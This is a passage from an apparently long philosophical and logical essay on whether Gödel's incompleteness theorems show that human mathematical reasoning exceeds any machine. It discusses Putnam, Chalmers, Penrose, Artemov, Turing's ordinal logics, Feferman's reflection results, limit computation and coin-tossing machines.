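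Asvin G. argues that mathematicians can create a concept like this while working on a single problem, but that AI systems could not yet do so, since their concepts stay fixed during any one episode of reasoning. A language model's internal settings typically do not change while it works on a problem, but it can write down a new definition and use it in the rest of its reasoning, much as a person can with pencil and paper. The network algorithm of November 2026 may be a counterexample to his claim, if the ideas behind it include a concept that the AI created for the problem.

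## Whether reasoners can know that their own reasoning is sound

Turing was willing to let a thinking machine make mistakes. Lucas and Penrose compared machines with mathematicians whose settled conclusions are all true. Their arguments work only if someone can know that a certain body of reasoning contains no errors, so it matters a great deal whose reasoning it is and how that someone could know.

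### Putnam's objection

Putnam published his objection in 1960, the year before Lucas's paper. A mathematician who studies a formal system S can prove that if S is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. But if S contains enough arithmetic, it can prove this conditional too, so she can prove something S cannot only if she can also establish that S is consistent.

Chalmers argues that if a sound system F captured all our reasoning, we should expect to be able to prove that F's Gödel sentence is true if F is consistent, but not that F is consistent or that the sentence is true. So if we could prove only this conditional about some very complicated system, that would be no evidence that our minds surpass it.

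Raatikainen thinks the objection is about whether we can tell that any *given* system is consistent, not whether human beings are consistent, as people often assume. Suppose we add Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, to Robinson arithmetic as an axiom. If the conjecture is false, a finite calculation exposes a counterexample, so the new system is inconsistent. If it is true, all the axioms are true and the system is consistent. Someone who could always tell whether a system is consistent could therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture, and every statement of the form "p never halts", in the same way.

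Raatikainen adds that our confidence in consistency comes in degrees. Hardly anyone doubts that Robinson arithmetic is consistent, and Peano arithmetic is almost as safe. Standard set theory leaves some room for reasonable doubt, and the doubt grows with each stronger axiom of infinity. For some of these axioms, the main evidence is that they seem to avoid the known paradoxes and nobody has yet derived a contradiction from them. This is good evidence, but it doesn't make us as certain as we are that 2 + 2 = 4, and Lucas needs that certainty for every consistent machine.

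### Systems that seemed consistent

Martin Davis made a similar objection to Penrose in *Is mathematical insight algorithmic?* (1990). He pointed out that an algorithm can take any consistent set of axioms and produce a truth that does not follow from them. So any insight in Penrose's argument must be in seeing that the axioms are consistent, and eminent logicians have been wrong about whether axioms are consistent.

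The best-known case is the German logician Gottlob Frege, who tried to derive arithmetic from logic in a work whose first volume appeared in 1893. One of his axioms implied that for every property there is a set of exactly the things that have it. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. This set would be a member of itself if and only if it was not, so the axiom led to a contradiction. The second volume was already in press, and Frege could only add an appendix admitting the problem. He had relied on the axiom, although he wrote in the appendix that it had never seemed as obvious to him as the others.

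Suppose someone had applied Lucas's method to Frege's system in 1900. They would have constructed its Gödel sentence, which is equivalent to the claim that the system does not prove that sentence, and declared it true. But Frege's system was inconsistent, so it proved every sentence, including its Gödel sentence, which was therefore false.

Davis kept an "honor roll" of logicians who had seriously proposed inconsistent systems. *inconsistency* (2006), his message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, explains why he included Rosser, who was angry with him for being listed. Rosser had strengthened Gödel's first theorem, so he understood consistency better than almost anyone. Yet he based a logic textbook on a set theory by W. V. Quine and included a chapter on the axiom of choice, which lets one choose a member from each of infinitely many sets at once. Ernst Specker proved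 that Quine's theory is inconsistent with the axiom.

Davis was a mechanist, but he did not think these failures proved mechanism. According to *Martin Davis* (De Mol, Matiyasevich and colleagues, 2025), he concluded only that Gödel's theorem "has nothing decisive to contribute to the discussion". He would have been very sceptical of a proof that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, but he would not say that he *knew* such a proof must be wrong.

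### Lucas's replies about inconsistency

A mechanist could also claim that human beings are inconsistent machines, in which case Gödel's theorems would not apply to them. Lucas replied in 1961 that our inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. He thought that people give up at least one of their claims when they notice a contradiction, while an inconsistent machine would go on producing both. It would also produce every other statement, which people do not do, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

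This is a good reply to someone who thinks people are like a machine that prints every statement, but a reasoner can be inconsistent in other ways. The shortest proof of a contradiction may be so long that nobody ever reaches it. Davis tried to derive 0 = 1 by computer from the inconsistent system in Rosser's book, and failed. A mathematician who reasoned from the same axioms might work for a lifetime without noticing anything wrong. A machine could also use a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement.

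Machines can also detect contradictions. Many theorem-proving programs assume the negation of the statement to be proved and search for a contradiction, and a programmer could make a machine withdraw an axiom whenever it found one. But neither the machine nor the mathematician can conclude that no contradictions remain just because past ones were corrected.

In 1976 Lucas replied differently, suggesting that perhaps we must assume our own consistency "if thought is to be possible at ...", much as we assume that nature is uniform. This plausibly describes how people reason, since it would be hard to do mathematics while seriously expecting each proof to be contradicted by another. But an assumption that someone has to make may still be false.

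A machine could also assume that it is consistent. In a 1990 commentary on Penrose, Chalmers wrote that we accept Gödel sentences because we have a "built-in faith" that our mathematical systems are consistent, and that it would not be difficult in principle to build this faith into a machine. The machine could act as if it were consistent without contradicting any theorem. But if it used its own consistency as a premise in proofs, it would become inconsistent, by the second incompleteness theorem. Lucas has the same two options. If he only acts as if he were consistent, he hasn't proved the Gödel sentence. If he uses his consistency as a premise, he needs a reason to think that he would remain consistent when the machine would not.

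He could look for that reason outside the system, as Gentzen did when he proved Peano arithmetic consistent. Krajewski (1988), in *Did Gödel Prove that We Are Not Machines?*, answers that such a proof requires a stronger theory, so at some point people have to accept consistency "as an act of faith". He adds that mathematicians are not at all afraid of fundamental contradictions. People can step outside Peano arithmetic, but it is not clear what it would mean for them to step outside all their own reasoning.

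### What it means to idealise away mistakes

Actual mathematicians make mistakes that others accept. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it was accepted until Percy Heawood found the error in 1890. The computer scientist Drew McDermott used this example against Penrose. Penrose replied that such mistakes can be corrected and that his argument concerns only what mathematicians find "unassailably true".

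"Unassailable" can mean two things. It can mean that competent mathematicians have examined a statement and found no room for doubt. People can recognise such statements, but some of them may be false, as Kempe's proof suggests. It can also mean that no amount of further criticism would ever overturn the statement. It is much more plausible that all statements of this second kind are true, but nobody can be sure which of their present beliefs are among them. Penrose needs a single class of statements that mathematicians can both recognise and know to be free of error.

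The idealisation is not unreasonable in itself. People sometimes make mistakes when adding a long column of figures, even though they are following a correct method. Chalmers accepts that we may have a sound underlying competence, and he warns mechanists against relying entirely on human error. If the Gödelian arguments failed only because humans make errors, no sound system could match certain parts of our arithmetical ability, and we could see the truth of some Gödel sentences only because we are unsound. He finds this very implausible, so he grants that idealised mathematicians are sound and asks whether they could know it.

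### Penrose's second argument

Penrose's first argument requires mathematicians to examine an algorithm and recognise that it is sound. His second argument, in *Shadows of the Mind*, does not require this. He presented it mainly through an imaginary dialogue with a robot mathematician. Of the nine critics he replied to in 1996, only Chalmers discussed it in detail.

Let "Ada is F" mean that the formal system F proves exactly the mathematical statements that Ada, an idealised mathematician, can establish beyond doubt. In Chalmers's version, the argument runs roughly as follows:

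1. Suppose Ada knows that she is F.
2. Ada knows that whatever she can establish is true. She therefore knows that F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with "Ada is F" as an extra axiom. The axiom is true by supposition, so Ada knows that F′ is sound too, and therefore consistent.
4. Ada can therefore conclude that G(F′), the Gödel sentence of F′, is true.
5. By the first incompleteness theorem, F′ does not prove G(F′).
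6. But Ada used only her ordinary reasoning, which F captures, and the fact that she is F. These are exactly the resources of F′, so F′ does prove G(F′).
7. This is a contradiction, so Ada does not know that she is F.

Ada trusts F because she trusts herself and supposes that she is F, so she never has to inspect F's rules. Chalmers's reply to the first argument, that F might be as complicated as a brain, therefore doesn't help here.

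Penrose thought he could prove more. Ada need not know that she is F. She can suppose that she is and conclude, "If I am F, then G(F′) is true," where F′ is F with "Ada is F" added as an axiom. If she really is F, then F proves this conditional too, so F′ proves G(F′), which is impossible. On this version of the argument, Ada is not F, whether or not anyone could find out. Penrose concluded that no system anyone could show us captures our mathematical reasoning.

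### A contradiction without a machine

Chalmers admits that the argument is challenging and lacks the obvious flaws of the earlier ones, but he traces the contradiction to step 2. At Daryl McCullough's suggestion, he adapts a result of the logician Martin Löb to argue that reasoners who are certain of their own consistency contradict themselves even if they are not machines.

Suppose Ada knows basic arithmetic, draws simple logical conclusions, can tell what she believes, and knows all this about herself. Gödel's method gives a sentence H equivalent to "Ada does not believe H".

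1. If Ada believed H, she would also believe that she believes H.
2. She would believe that she does not believe H, because this is equivalent to H. So she would believe a contradiction.
3. Ada can follow steps 1 and 2. If she is certain that she believes no contradiction, she concludes that she does not believe H.
4. But that conclusion is equivalent to H, so she now believes H, and by steps 1 and 2 she believes a contradiction.

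Benacerraf's similar paradox about N assumed that whatever Ada can prove is true. This argument requires only that she be certain she is consistent, and it does not depend on whether a machine could produce her beliefs. Chalmers concludes that Penrose blamed the wrong assumption, and that perhaps we are sound but cannot know it beyond doubt.

Reinhardt and Carlson avoided this conclusion by treating "knowable" as an operator, which prevents the construction of H. Carlson's machine knows, without contradiction, that whatever it knows is true. So belief in one's own soundness leads to a contradiction only if one can also describe one's beliefs in the language of arithmetic or set theory, as someone who knew their own program could.

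McCullough (1995), in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, points out that such a description need not be a program. A mathematical theory of the brain, if science ever produced one, could presumably define which statements an idealised brain would find unassailable, even if no machine could list them. His example is standard set theory with every truth of arithmetic added as an axiom. No machine can list this system's theorems, but set theory can define them, and the system still cannot prove its own consistency. Penrose's assumptions would therefore rule out every mathematical theory of the mind, including the non-computable one he hoped physics would provide.

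McCullough also describes an experiment that makes the result less mysterious. A subject answers questions by pressing a "yes" or a "no" button, and the experimenter asks, "Will you press the 'no' button?" Either answer would be wrong. A truthful subject presses nothing, but can still know privately that the correct answer is no. In a second version, probes replace the buttons. They read the subject's beliefs and light a "yes" or a "no" lamp, and the experimenter asks, "Will the 'no' lamp light up?" A subject whose beliefs are all true will not light it, so the correct answer is again no, but believing this would light the lamp and make the belief false. A subject who reasons "my beliefs are all true, so the lamp will stay dark" is therefore mistaken, and thinking harder would not help.

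### Whether restricting the argument saves it

Penrose replied that a reasoner can safely trust itself if that trust covers only one kind of statement. He imagined a reasoner that asserts every true statement of the form "p never halts" and nothing else. It can correctly believe, without asserting it, that all its assertions are true. The problematic sentence does not have the permitted form, so the reasoner never has to assert it. Because *Shadows of the Mind* also restricts the relevant assertions to this form, Penrose considered his argument safe from Chalmers's objection.

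He is right that a reasoner can sometimes trust itself without contradiction. But his reasoner is not a machine, since no machine can list exactly the programs that never halt. For a machine, the claim that it never asserts a certain sentence is a claim that a program never halts, so the restriction doesn't exclude the troublesome sentence. The example shows that a non-mechanical reasoner of the right kind could trust itself and use this trust in its assertions, but not that humans are such reasoners, which is what Penrose was trying to prove.

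Koellner raises a related objection, that Penrose's argument applies the rules for introducing truth and knowledge to statements that may lack a determinate truth value. "Ada is F" is a statement about everything Ada can know, and step 3 requires whatever follows from it to be true, including further statements about truth and knowledge. A typed truth predicate cannot apply to such statements, so Koellner used an untyped one in his system DTK.

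Corradini and Galvan reply that both steps become legitimate if one takes the statements to be about arithmetic alone. Even so, they find, the argument shows only that people would know some truth outside arithmetic that F does not prove. F could still prove everything people can know about numbers, so this version would not refute mechanism about arithmetic.

### Consistency as infinitely many statements

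All these arguments rely on the premise that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, denies this and claims that recent results, including his own, dismantle the Lucas-Penrose argument. He accepts Gödel's theorem but thinks Con(Peano arithmetic), the single sentence stating that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1, is the wrong way to express consistency. He replaces it with an infinite list of statements: 0 does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not, 2 does not, and so on.

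If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it proves each statement on the list by a finite calculation. Artemov adds a uniform method that takes any number n encoding a proof and finds a limit on how complex the formulas in that proof are. Arithmetic can define truth for formulas up to any fixed complexity, though not for all its formulas at once. The method uses such a definition to show that the axioms in the proof are true and that each step preserves truth, so the last line is not 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic can also prove that this method works for every n.

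Artemov's method still does not let Peano arithmetic prove the single sentence "no n encodes a proof of a contradiction". Peano arithmetic does prove that, for every n, it can prove that n does not encode such a proof. To get from this to the single sentence, it would need the general principle that what it proves in these cases is true. Artemov shows that his method adds no new theorems.

The program c searches Peano arithmetic for a contradiction. Peano arithmetic can prove of any particular step that c is still running, and it can prove that it will always be able to do this, but it cannot prove that c never halts. Lucas and Penrose say people can see this kind of truth and the machine cannot prove it, so the reply does not affect their comparison.

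Artemov answers that the single sentence is too strong, because Peano arithmetic also has unintended interpretations with infinite "numbers" that encode no real proof. This explains why the sentence is unprovable, but gives no reason to think it means something else. Every general statement about whole numbers has the same unintended interpretations, and mathematicians who say that c never halts are talking about the ordinary numbers.

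Using the method as evidence of consistency also raises a problem. Artemov describes a trivial alternative, which first checks whether n encodes a proof of 0 = 1. If n does not, the alternative writes out the calculation that shows this. If n does, it uses the contradiction to prove that n does *not* encode such a proof, since everything follows from a contradiction. Peano arithmetic can also prove that this alternative always works, and similar reasoning applies to inconsistent systems. Artemov excludes such tricks by requiring that the method come from a genuine informal proof. That is reasonable, but the assurance of consistency then comes from the informal proof, and people have to judge whether its assumptions are true, as Putnam said they would.

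### Systems that are accurate and trusted

Putnam's condition reappears in a theorem about AI systems. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no system can have all three properties in their title, which they define as follows:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer, though it may decline to answer.
- Certain people *trust* it if they assume that it is accurate, for whatever reason.
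- It has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human being has a provably correct solution.

The simplest case of the proof concerns a system A that always either answers a question or declines to. Let g be a program that runs A on the question "Does g always halt?", then runs forever if A answers yes and halts otherwise. A yes would be false. If A is accurate, it therefore never answers yes, so g halts. People who trust A can prove that g halts, even though A cannot give that answer.

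A similar limit applies to finite problems. For any number T, there is a program that does not halt within T steps. People who trust A can give a short proof of this, whose length does not depend on T, but A must run for almost T steps to reach the same answer.

Panigrahy and Sharan claim to separate human reasoning only from AI systems that are accurate and that someone trusts, and they contrast this with Lucas and Penrose's attempt to separate it from every possible AI system. They need the restriction because the human proof assumes that A is accurate. This assumption may rest only on a good record in tests, and if it is wrong, the conclusion that g halts may also be wrong. Without the assumption, people can prove only that if A is accurate then g halts, and A may be able to prove that too.

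So the advantage comes from being able to trust A from the outside, and a second machine that assumed A was accurate would have the same advantage. If A relied on its own accuracy, it would answer yes, and g would run for ever. The subject in McCullough's experiment is in the same position as A. An onlooker who trusts the subject's beliefs can correctly conclude that the "no" lamp will stay dark, but the subject cannot believe this without lighting the lamp.

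## Whether adding new principles step by step escapes a fixed machine

When a second machine assumes that a first one is accurate, it can prove something that the first cannot. A third machine can then assume that the second is accurate, and so on. Gödel and Turing both thought that mathematicians advance in roughly this way, by accepting principles that their earlier methods did not include. Because each machine has a fixed program and the next one can prove more, someone who passes through the whole series might seem not to be equivalent to any machine.

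### One machine for the whole series

Adding new principles step by step does not escape a fixed machine if a computable rule leads from each machine to the next. Let m₀, m₁, m₂ and so on be the machines' programs, and let U be a machine that works in rounds. In round k, U uses the rule to work out the programs from m₀ to mₖ, runs each of them for k steps, and prints whatever they print. If m₇ prints a statement at its 5,000th step, U prints that statement in round 5,000. U therefore prints exactly the statements that the machines in the series print between them. Its table is finite, because it needs only m₀, the rule and the instructions of a universal machine.

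If every machine in the series is sound, so is U. Some true statement of the form "d never halts" is then missing from U's list, and no machine in the series lists it either. Someone who follows the rule for ever is carrying out one fixed procedure, even though their methods keep changing. The same is true of a program that keeps rewriting itself without outside help, and of someone who keeps applying the computable function of Post's creative set. It would also be true of a mind whose states grow without limit, as Gödel imagined, if a computable rule produced those states.

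Gödel knew this. In a conversation with Wang quoted by Copeland, he considered a race of theorem-proving machines and said that if its general plan is mechanical, "the whole race can be summarized in one machine". A race that no single machine could match would therefore need a non-mechanical plan. Copeland thinks the remark clarifies the issue, but complains that Gödel did not explain what such a plan would be or what would make it uncomputable.

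Some series of machines follow no computable rule. In one example, all the true statements of the form "p never halts" are put in order of program number, and the nth machine lists what follows from Peano arithmetic and the first n of these statements. Each machine is an ordinary Turing machine. Together they list all the true statements of this form and no false ones, which no single Turing machine can do. But for any n, a finite table could contain the programs of the first n machines, so no finite stretch of the history of mathematics could show that its new principles were not being added mechanically.

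A rule may also leave a choice between adding an undecided statement and adding its negation. U could follow both branches but would then print contradictory statements. A reasoner who always took the correct branch might do better than any machine, so it matters how the reasoner would choose.

### Adding consistency statements for ever

Turing's ordinal logics let us examine this question in a precise case. An ordinal logic, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinal logics* (1998) defines it, is a uniform mechanical way of assigning a formal system to each representation of an ordinal. The simplest example starts with Peano arithmetic, F₀, and adds its consistency statement:

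F₁ = F₀ + Con(F₀), F₂ = F₁ + Con(F₁), and so on.

Adding a system's consistency statement as a new axiom seems harmless at each step. *Truth and Turing* suggests that no one would work in Peano arithmetic if they believed its consistency statement was false. Yet by the second incompleteness theorem, each new system proves something that the previous one could not.

The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the finite stages. Its system, F_ω, contains everything in F₀, F₁, F₂ and all the later finite stages. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so a contradiction in F_ω would already be a contradiction in one of the earlier systems. But F_ω is also a formal system, and it cannot prove its own consistency. We can therefore add Con(F_ω) to get the system for ω + 1, then continue through ω + 2 and ω + 3 to ω + ω and much larger ordinals.

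To write down Con(F_ω) as a sentence of arithmetic, we have to specify a program that lists the axioms of F_ω. We therefore need a name for each stage that a machine can use. Turing used formulas of Church's calculus, but logicians now usually use a system due to Kleene, in which whole numbers serve as *notations* for ordinals. In outline, its rules are as follows:

- The number 0 is the notation for the ordinal 0.
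- If a is a notation for an ordinal, suc(a) is a notation for the next ordinal.
- Suppose that program e answers each of the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on with a notation, and that each answer comes before the next in the system. Then lim(e) is a notation for the first ordinal after all of theirs.

The notations suc(a) and lim(e) are numbers from which a machine can recover a and e. Let F[a] be the system with notation a. F[suc(a)] is F[a] plus the statement that F[a] is consistent, and F[lim(e)] combines the systems whose notations e produces.

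An infinite ordinal has many notations. A program that outputs the notations for 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on gives a notation for ω, and so does one that outputs those for 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The systems built from these two notations have the same theorems. But the consistency statements added at ω + 1 refer to different programs, and Peano arithmetic may be unable to prove the statements equivalent. Turing found that ω + 1 is the first stage at which two notations for the same ordinal can lead to systems of different strength.

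Each notation a gives an ordinary formal system, because a machine can work out all the earlier stages from a. Adding principles step by step up to a given notation therefore never goes beyond what a single machine can do. Going further would require using all the notations, and no machine can pick them out. To know that lim(e) is a notation, one has to know that e produces an output for every input and that all of these infinitely many outputs are correct.

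Turing pointed out that if a machine could recognise the ordinal notations, a single system would prove everything the ordinal logic proved, and that system would be incomplete. No machine can recognise them, so the systems might together prove every truth of some interesting kind.

### Turing's completeness theorem

Turing proved in 1939 that for every true statement of the form "every n has property P", where a machine can check P, there is a notation a for ω + 1 such that F[a] proves the statement. This includes every true statement of the form "p never halts". A machine can compute a from the statement.

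Turing's own example was Fermat's last theorem, that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xᵏ + yᵏ = zᵏ when k is a whole number greater than 2. Let "n has P" mean that n does not encode a counterexample. *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a proof that runs roughly as follows.

1. Let e be a program that, given n, checks all the numbers from 0 to n. If they all have P, it answers with the notation for n. If one of them lacks P, it answers suc(lim(e)). (The theorem of Kleene that let Alexander's machine know its own code also lets e refer to its own code.)
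2. If every number has P, the answers are the notations for 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. So lim(e) is a notation for ω, and suc(lim(e)) is a notation for ω + 1.
3. Now suppose that some number lacks P. From that number on, e answers suc(lim(e)), so F[lim(e)] includes F[suc(lim(e))]. But F[suc(lim(e))] has the consistency of F[lim(e)] as an axiom. F[lim(e)] therefore proves its own consistency, and by the second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.
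4. Peano arithmetic can carry out the reasoning in step 3, so it proves that if F[lim(e)] is consistent, every number has P. F[suc(lim(e))] has this consistency as an axiom, so it proves that every number has P.

In 1939 anyone could have written down the program e, and with it a formal system that proves Fermat's last theorem in a fairly short argument. Everyone would have rightly rejected the proof, because steps 3 and 4 do not assume that the theorem is true. The system would prove it even if there were a counterexample, but would then be inconsistent. The proof establishes the theorem only if suc(lim(e)) is a notation, which is the case exactly when every number has P. We now know that suc(lim(e)) is a notation, because Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s by quite different means.

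The long series of consistency statements contributes nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this by applying the same trick to Peano arithmetic alone. It defines the axioms as the usual ones, plus 0 = 1 if some number lacks P. If every number has P, this definition gives exactly the usual axioms. But the statement that the axioms so defined are consistent immediately implies that every number has P. Turing's proof has to go as far as ω + 1 because ω is the first stage that allows such a misleading definition.

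Turing wrote that the theorem "as usual is of no value", since anyone who used it to prove Fermat's last theorem would be assuming Fermat's theorem when they accepted the notation. He had hoped to use large ordinals with simple descriptions, but got "small ordinals expressed in a very complex and artificial way". Still, he learned something about ordinal logics from the theorem. He wrote of a similar result that any objection to these logics has to be "something more subtle than incompleteness".

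Turing had also hoped to measure how deep a theorem is by the smallest ordinal needed to prove it. This makes sense only if all the notations for an ordinal lead to equally strong systems, and he showed that such a logic could not be complete. Suppose that the strength of a system depended only on its ordinal, and that the system for ω + 1 proved a statement B that no system for a finite ordinal proves. With a more general kind of notation, a machine can turn any program p into a notation that represents ω + 1 if p never halts and a finite ordinal if it does. The machine could then list exactly the programs that never halt, by listing every p whose notation leads to a proof of B. No machine can do this, so there could be no such B, and the infinite stages would add nothing to the finite ones.

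### Feferman's extension to all of arithmetic

Turing wanted to prove more than he did. He was mainly interested in statements that say a checkable condition holds for infinitely many numbers, such as "there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2". For these he used a principle somewhat stronger than consistency. Its general form, known as *local reflection*, adds to a system F every statement of the form "if F proves S, then S".

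Adding local reflection is not enough. Let F* be Peano arithmetic together with all the true statements of the form "every n has P", and suppose that F* proves everything that F[a] proves. Consider a new axiom, "if F[a] proves S, then S". If F[a] proves S, then F* also proves S, and therefore the axiom. If F[a] does not prove S, then F* contains the true statement "no number encodes a proof of S in F[a]", which implies the axiom. So adding local reflection never leads beyond F*, however many times it is repeated. Like the reasoner in the discussion of Gödel's disjunction who can always tell whether a program halts, F* cannot prove some true statements of the form "this program halts on every input", which are equivalent to statements of the kind that interested Turing.

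In 1962 Feferman succeeded with a stronger principle, *uniform reflection*. For each property that arithmetic can express, this principle adds the axiom "for every n, if F proves that n has the property, then n has it". It supplies the step missing from Artemov's argument, so one can conclude that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic.

Feferman proved that if we start with Peano arithmetic and repeatedly add uniform reflection, then for every true statement of arithmetic there is a notation a such that F[a] proves it. All the ordinals he needed are below ω^(ω^(ω+1)). In *Feferman's completeness theorem*, Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) worked out how far one has to go for statements of different complexity. If a true statement begins with "for every" and has 2n + 1 alternating blocks of "for every" and "there is", it is provable at a stage whose notation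 denotes an ordinal of at most ωⁿ⁺¹ + 1. For n = 0, this bound is Turing's ω + 1.

The truth of the statement being proved is again built into the notation, though in a far more complicated way, so this result is a weaker answer to Gödel's incompleteness theorems than it at first appears. Every truth of arithmetic does have a proof, and a person who trusts Peano arithmetic seems to be committed to every principle used in it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recognising that a is a notation is at least as hard as recognising that the statement it leads to is true.

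In one of their proofs, Pakhomov and colleagues construct, for any arithmetical statement, a program that orders certain whole numbers so that the ordering has no infinite descending sequence exactly if the statement is true. If there is no such sequence, one can prove the statement by adding reflection along the ordering. But to know that this is allowed, one has to know that there is no such sequence, which is the same as knowing that the statement is true.

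They describe Feferman's bound as essentially a negative result. Every arithmetical truth can be proved at some stage below one fixed ordinal, so the smallest ordinal at which a truth can be proved is not a good measure of that truth's strength. They add that the measure works if one allows only natural notations. Nobody has an exact definition of "natural", but it excludes programs such as e, which change their output if they find a counterexample.

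Feferman showed that some paths through the notations lead to all the truths of arithmetic, so a mathematician who followed one would not have to choose a new notation for every problem. But *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) points out that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the arithmetical truths themselves, and that Feferman emphasised how little the results imply about what we can know.

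### Accepting only notations that one can justify

These theorems leave open whether people have an unusual ability to recognise notations, and Gödel thought they might. Sieg reports that in the note Wang published in 1974, Gödel added a second example to that of stronger axioms of infinity. He suggested that defining orderings of the whole numbers that represent larger and larger ordinals might also become effective without being mechanical.

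People recognise many notations. For example, anyone who understands the definition accepts that there is a correct notation for ω + ω, and for ω². But a program can produce these too, so we need to ask how a person would continue beyond them.

Suppose a mathematician accepts a notation only after proving, in a system she already accepts, that it is one. (The language of these systems must be able to describe sets of numbers, because the language of arithmetic cannot express what it is to be a notation.) *Truth and Turing* mentions such progressions, which logicians call *autonomous*. A machine can do what she does. It lists the theorems of the first system, and whenever it finds a proof that some number a is a notation, it starts listing the theorems of F[a] too. By the argument about U, one machine therefore outputs everything she ever proves.

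To escape a fixed machine, a mathematician would have to accept notations that she cannot justify from what she already accepts, and do so correctly and repeatedly in a way that no program could reproduce. An ordinal logic makes it very clear where she would use this ability, as Turing intended, but it gives no reason to think that anyone has it.

### Machines that change their minds

The argument about U concerns machines that never remove a statement once they have listed it. The guessing machine in the discussion of Lucas, by contrast, lists the statement that a program never halts and removes it if the program halts. In 1965 E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam independently published theories of this kind of computation. A machine decides a question *in the limit* if it keeps giving answers, changes its answer only finitely many times, and ends up with the correct one.

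A program p computes n² + n + 41 for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and halts if the result is not prime. A second program, q, goes through the odd numbers and halts if it finds one whose square is even. The guessing machine starts by answering "never halts" for both. The first forty values that p computes, from 41 to 1601, are all prime, so the machine keeps its answer. At n = 40 the value is 1681, which is 41 × 41, so p halts and the machine changes its answer to "halts". It never changes its answer for q, which was correct from the start.

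Before p reached n = 40, the machine's record for p looked the same as its record for q. The machine eventually gives the correct answer about every program, changing its answer at most once, but it cannot signal when "never halts" is its final answer. A person can prove in a line or two that the square of an odd number is odd, so they can stop thinking about q.

A machine decides a set in the limit if it may revise its answers but eventually settles on the right one. Gold and Putnam showed that machines can decide in the limit exactly those sets that a machine with an oracle for the ordinary halting problem can decide. Revising answers therefore lets a machine solve the halting problem itself, but not the problem of whether a given program halts on every input. Suppose that a machine G could decide this in the limit. Let r be a program that, given n, runs G on the question of whether r halts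 on every input, and halts as soon as G answers "no" at its nth step or later. If G settles on "yes", r runs forever when n is large enough. If G settles on "no", r halts on every input. G is wrong in both cases, so no such machine exists.

- If G settles on "yes", then r fails to halt for large enough n, so G is wrong.
- If G settles on "no", then r halts on every input, and G is wrong again.

The guessing machine has a fixed program, but no machine that never withdraws a claim could list exactly the claims that the guessing machine never withdraws. So mathematicians who sometimes change their minds might also be following a fixed program, even if no machine could list exactly their settled opinions. If all those opinions counted as proved, mechanism would be false on the definition used here. But they would not be proofs in Gödel's sense, because the guesser is never entitled to be certain.

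### Tossing coins

Copeland suggested that a random element might make the development of new methods uncomputable. In one sense this is clearly possible. Only a vanishingly small proportion of infinite sequences of coin tosses are computable, so a machine that tosses a fair coin for ever and prints the results will, with probability 1, print a sequence that no Turing machine can compute.

But nobody can choose which uncomputable sequence it will be. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that if a machine with a fair coin has a nonzero chance of listing exactly the members of a particular set, a machine without a coin can list that set too.

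The proof uses a majority vote. Suppose a coin-tossing machine has a nonzero chance of listing exactly the set S. By a standard theorem of probability, this chance is greater than one half after some finite run of tosses. An ordinary machine can store that run and simulate all the ways the tosses might continue. It prints a number n once the coin-tossing machine has listed n in more than half of the continuations, weighted by probability.

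- If n belongs to S, more than half of the continuations eventually print it.
- If n does not belong to S, fewer than half do, because none of the successful continuations ever print it.

If no ordinary machine can list the truths of arithmetic, a machine that tosses coins has probability zero of listing them.

A mathematician might also use a coin to choose axioms. She starts with Peano arithmetic and at each stage constructs a Rosser sentence for the current system, which a consistent system of this kind can neither prove nor refute. She adds the sentence if the coin lands heads and its negation if it lands tails. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the system stays consistent at every stage. Different sequences of tosses give different systems, so with probability 1 no machine can list exactly the statements she eventually accepts. This process goes beyond every fixed machine, but it is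 no use for finding truths. The Rosser sentence of a consistent system is true, so every tail adds a falsehood. After ten tosses, the chance that all the new axioms are true is 1 in 1,024, whereas a machine that always added the Rosser sentence would add only true axioms.

A *consistent completion* of Peano arithmetic contains its axioms and, for each arithmetical statement, either the statement or its negation, but never leads to a contradiction. A result published by Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare in 1972 implies that a coin-tossing machine has probability zero of producing one. The theorem of 1956 is not enough to show this, because different runs of the machine could produce different completions.

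We can show why with another vote. Every completion contains an answer to the question "does program i print 0 and halt when given the number i?" If program i does halt on i, the answer must be correct, because Peano arithmetic can verify the finite calculation. Suppose that a coin-tossing machine had some chance of producing a completion. We could then store a run of tosses after which its chance of success was more than three quarters. For each i, an ordinary machine could start from that run and adopt the first answer given by more than a quarter of the continuations. At least one answer would pass this threshold. If program i halts on i, the wrong answer would not, because only unsuccessful continuations could give it, and they make up less than a quarter of the total.

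The ordinary machine would therefore be right about every program that halts on its own number. But we can build a program j that, given i, prints 1 if the machine answers "yes" about i and 0 if it answers "no", then halts. When j is given its own number, the machine's answer about j is wrong.

### Information from outside

Learning from teachers would let a machine escape the limits of a fixed machine only if the outside world kept supplying information forever, and no machine could generate that information. If the learning machine's surroundings were computable, a larger machine could simulate the two together, and the argument about U would apply. If the surroundings supplied only a finite amount of information, a programmer could have put it into the machine at the start.

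A small amount of outside information can be enough. Suppose a machine is given the number of programs among the first million that eventually halt. It can run all million side by side until that many have halted, and any still running will never halt. A number that fits into twenty binary digits therefore settles a million halting questions. With similar counts for the first two million programs, the first three million and so on, the machine could settle every halting question, so it would have the powers of an oracle machine.

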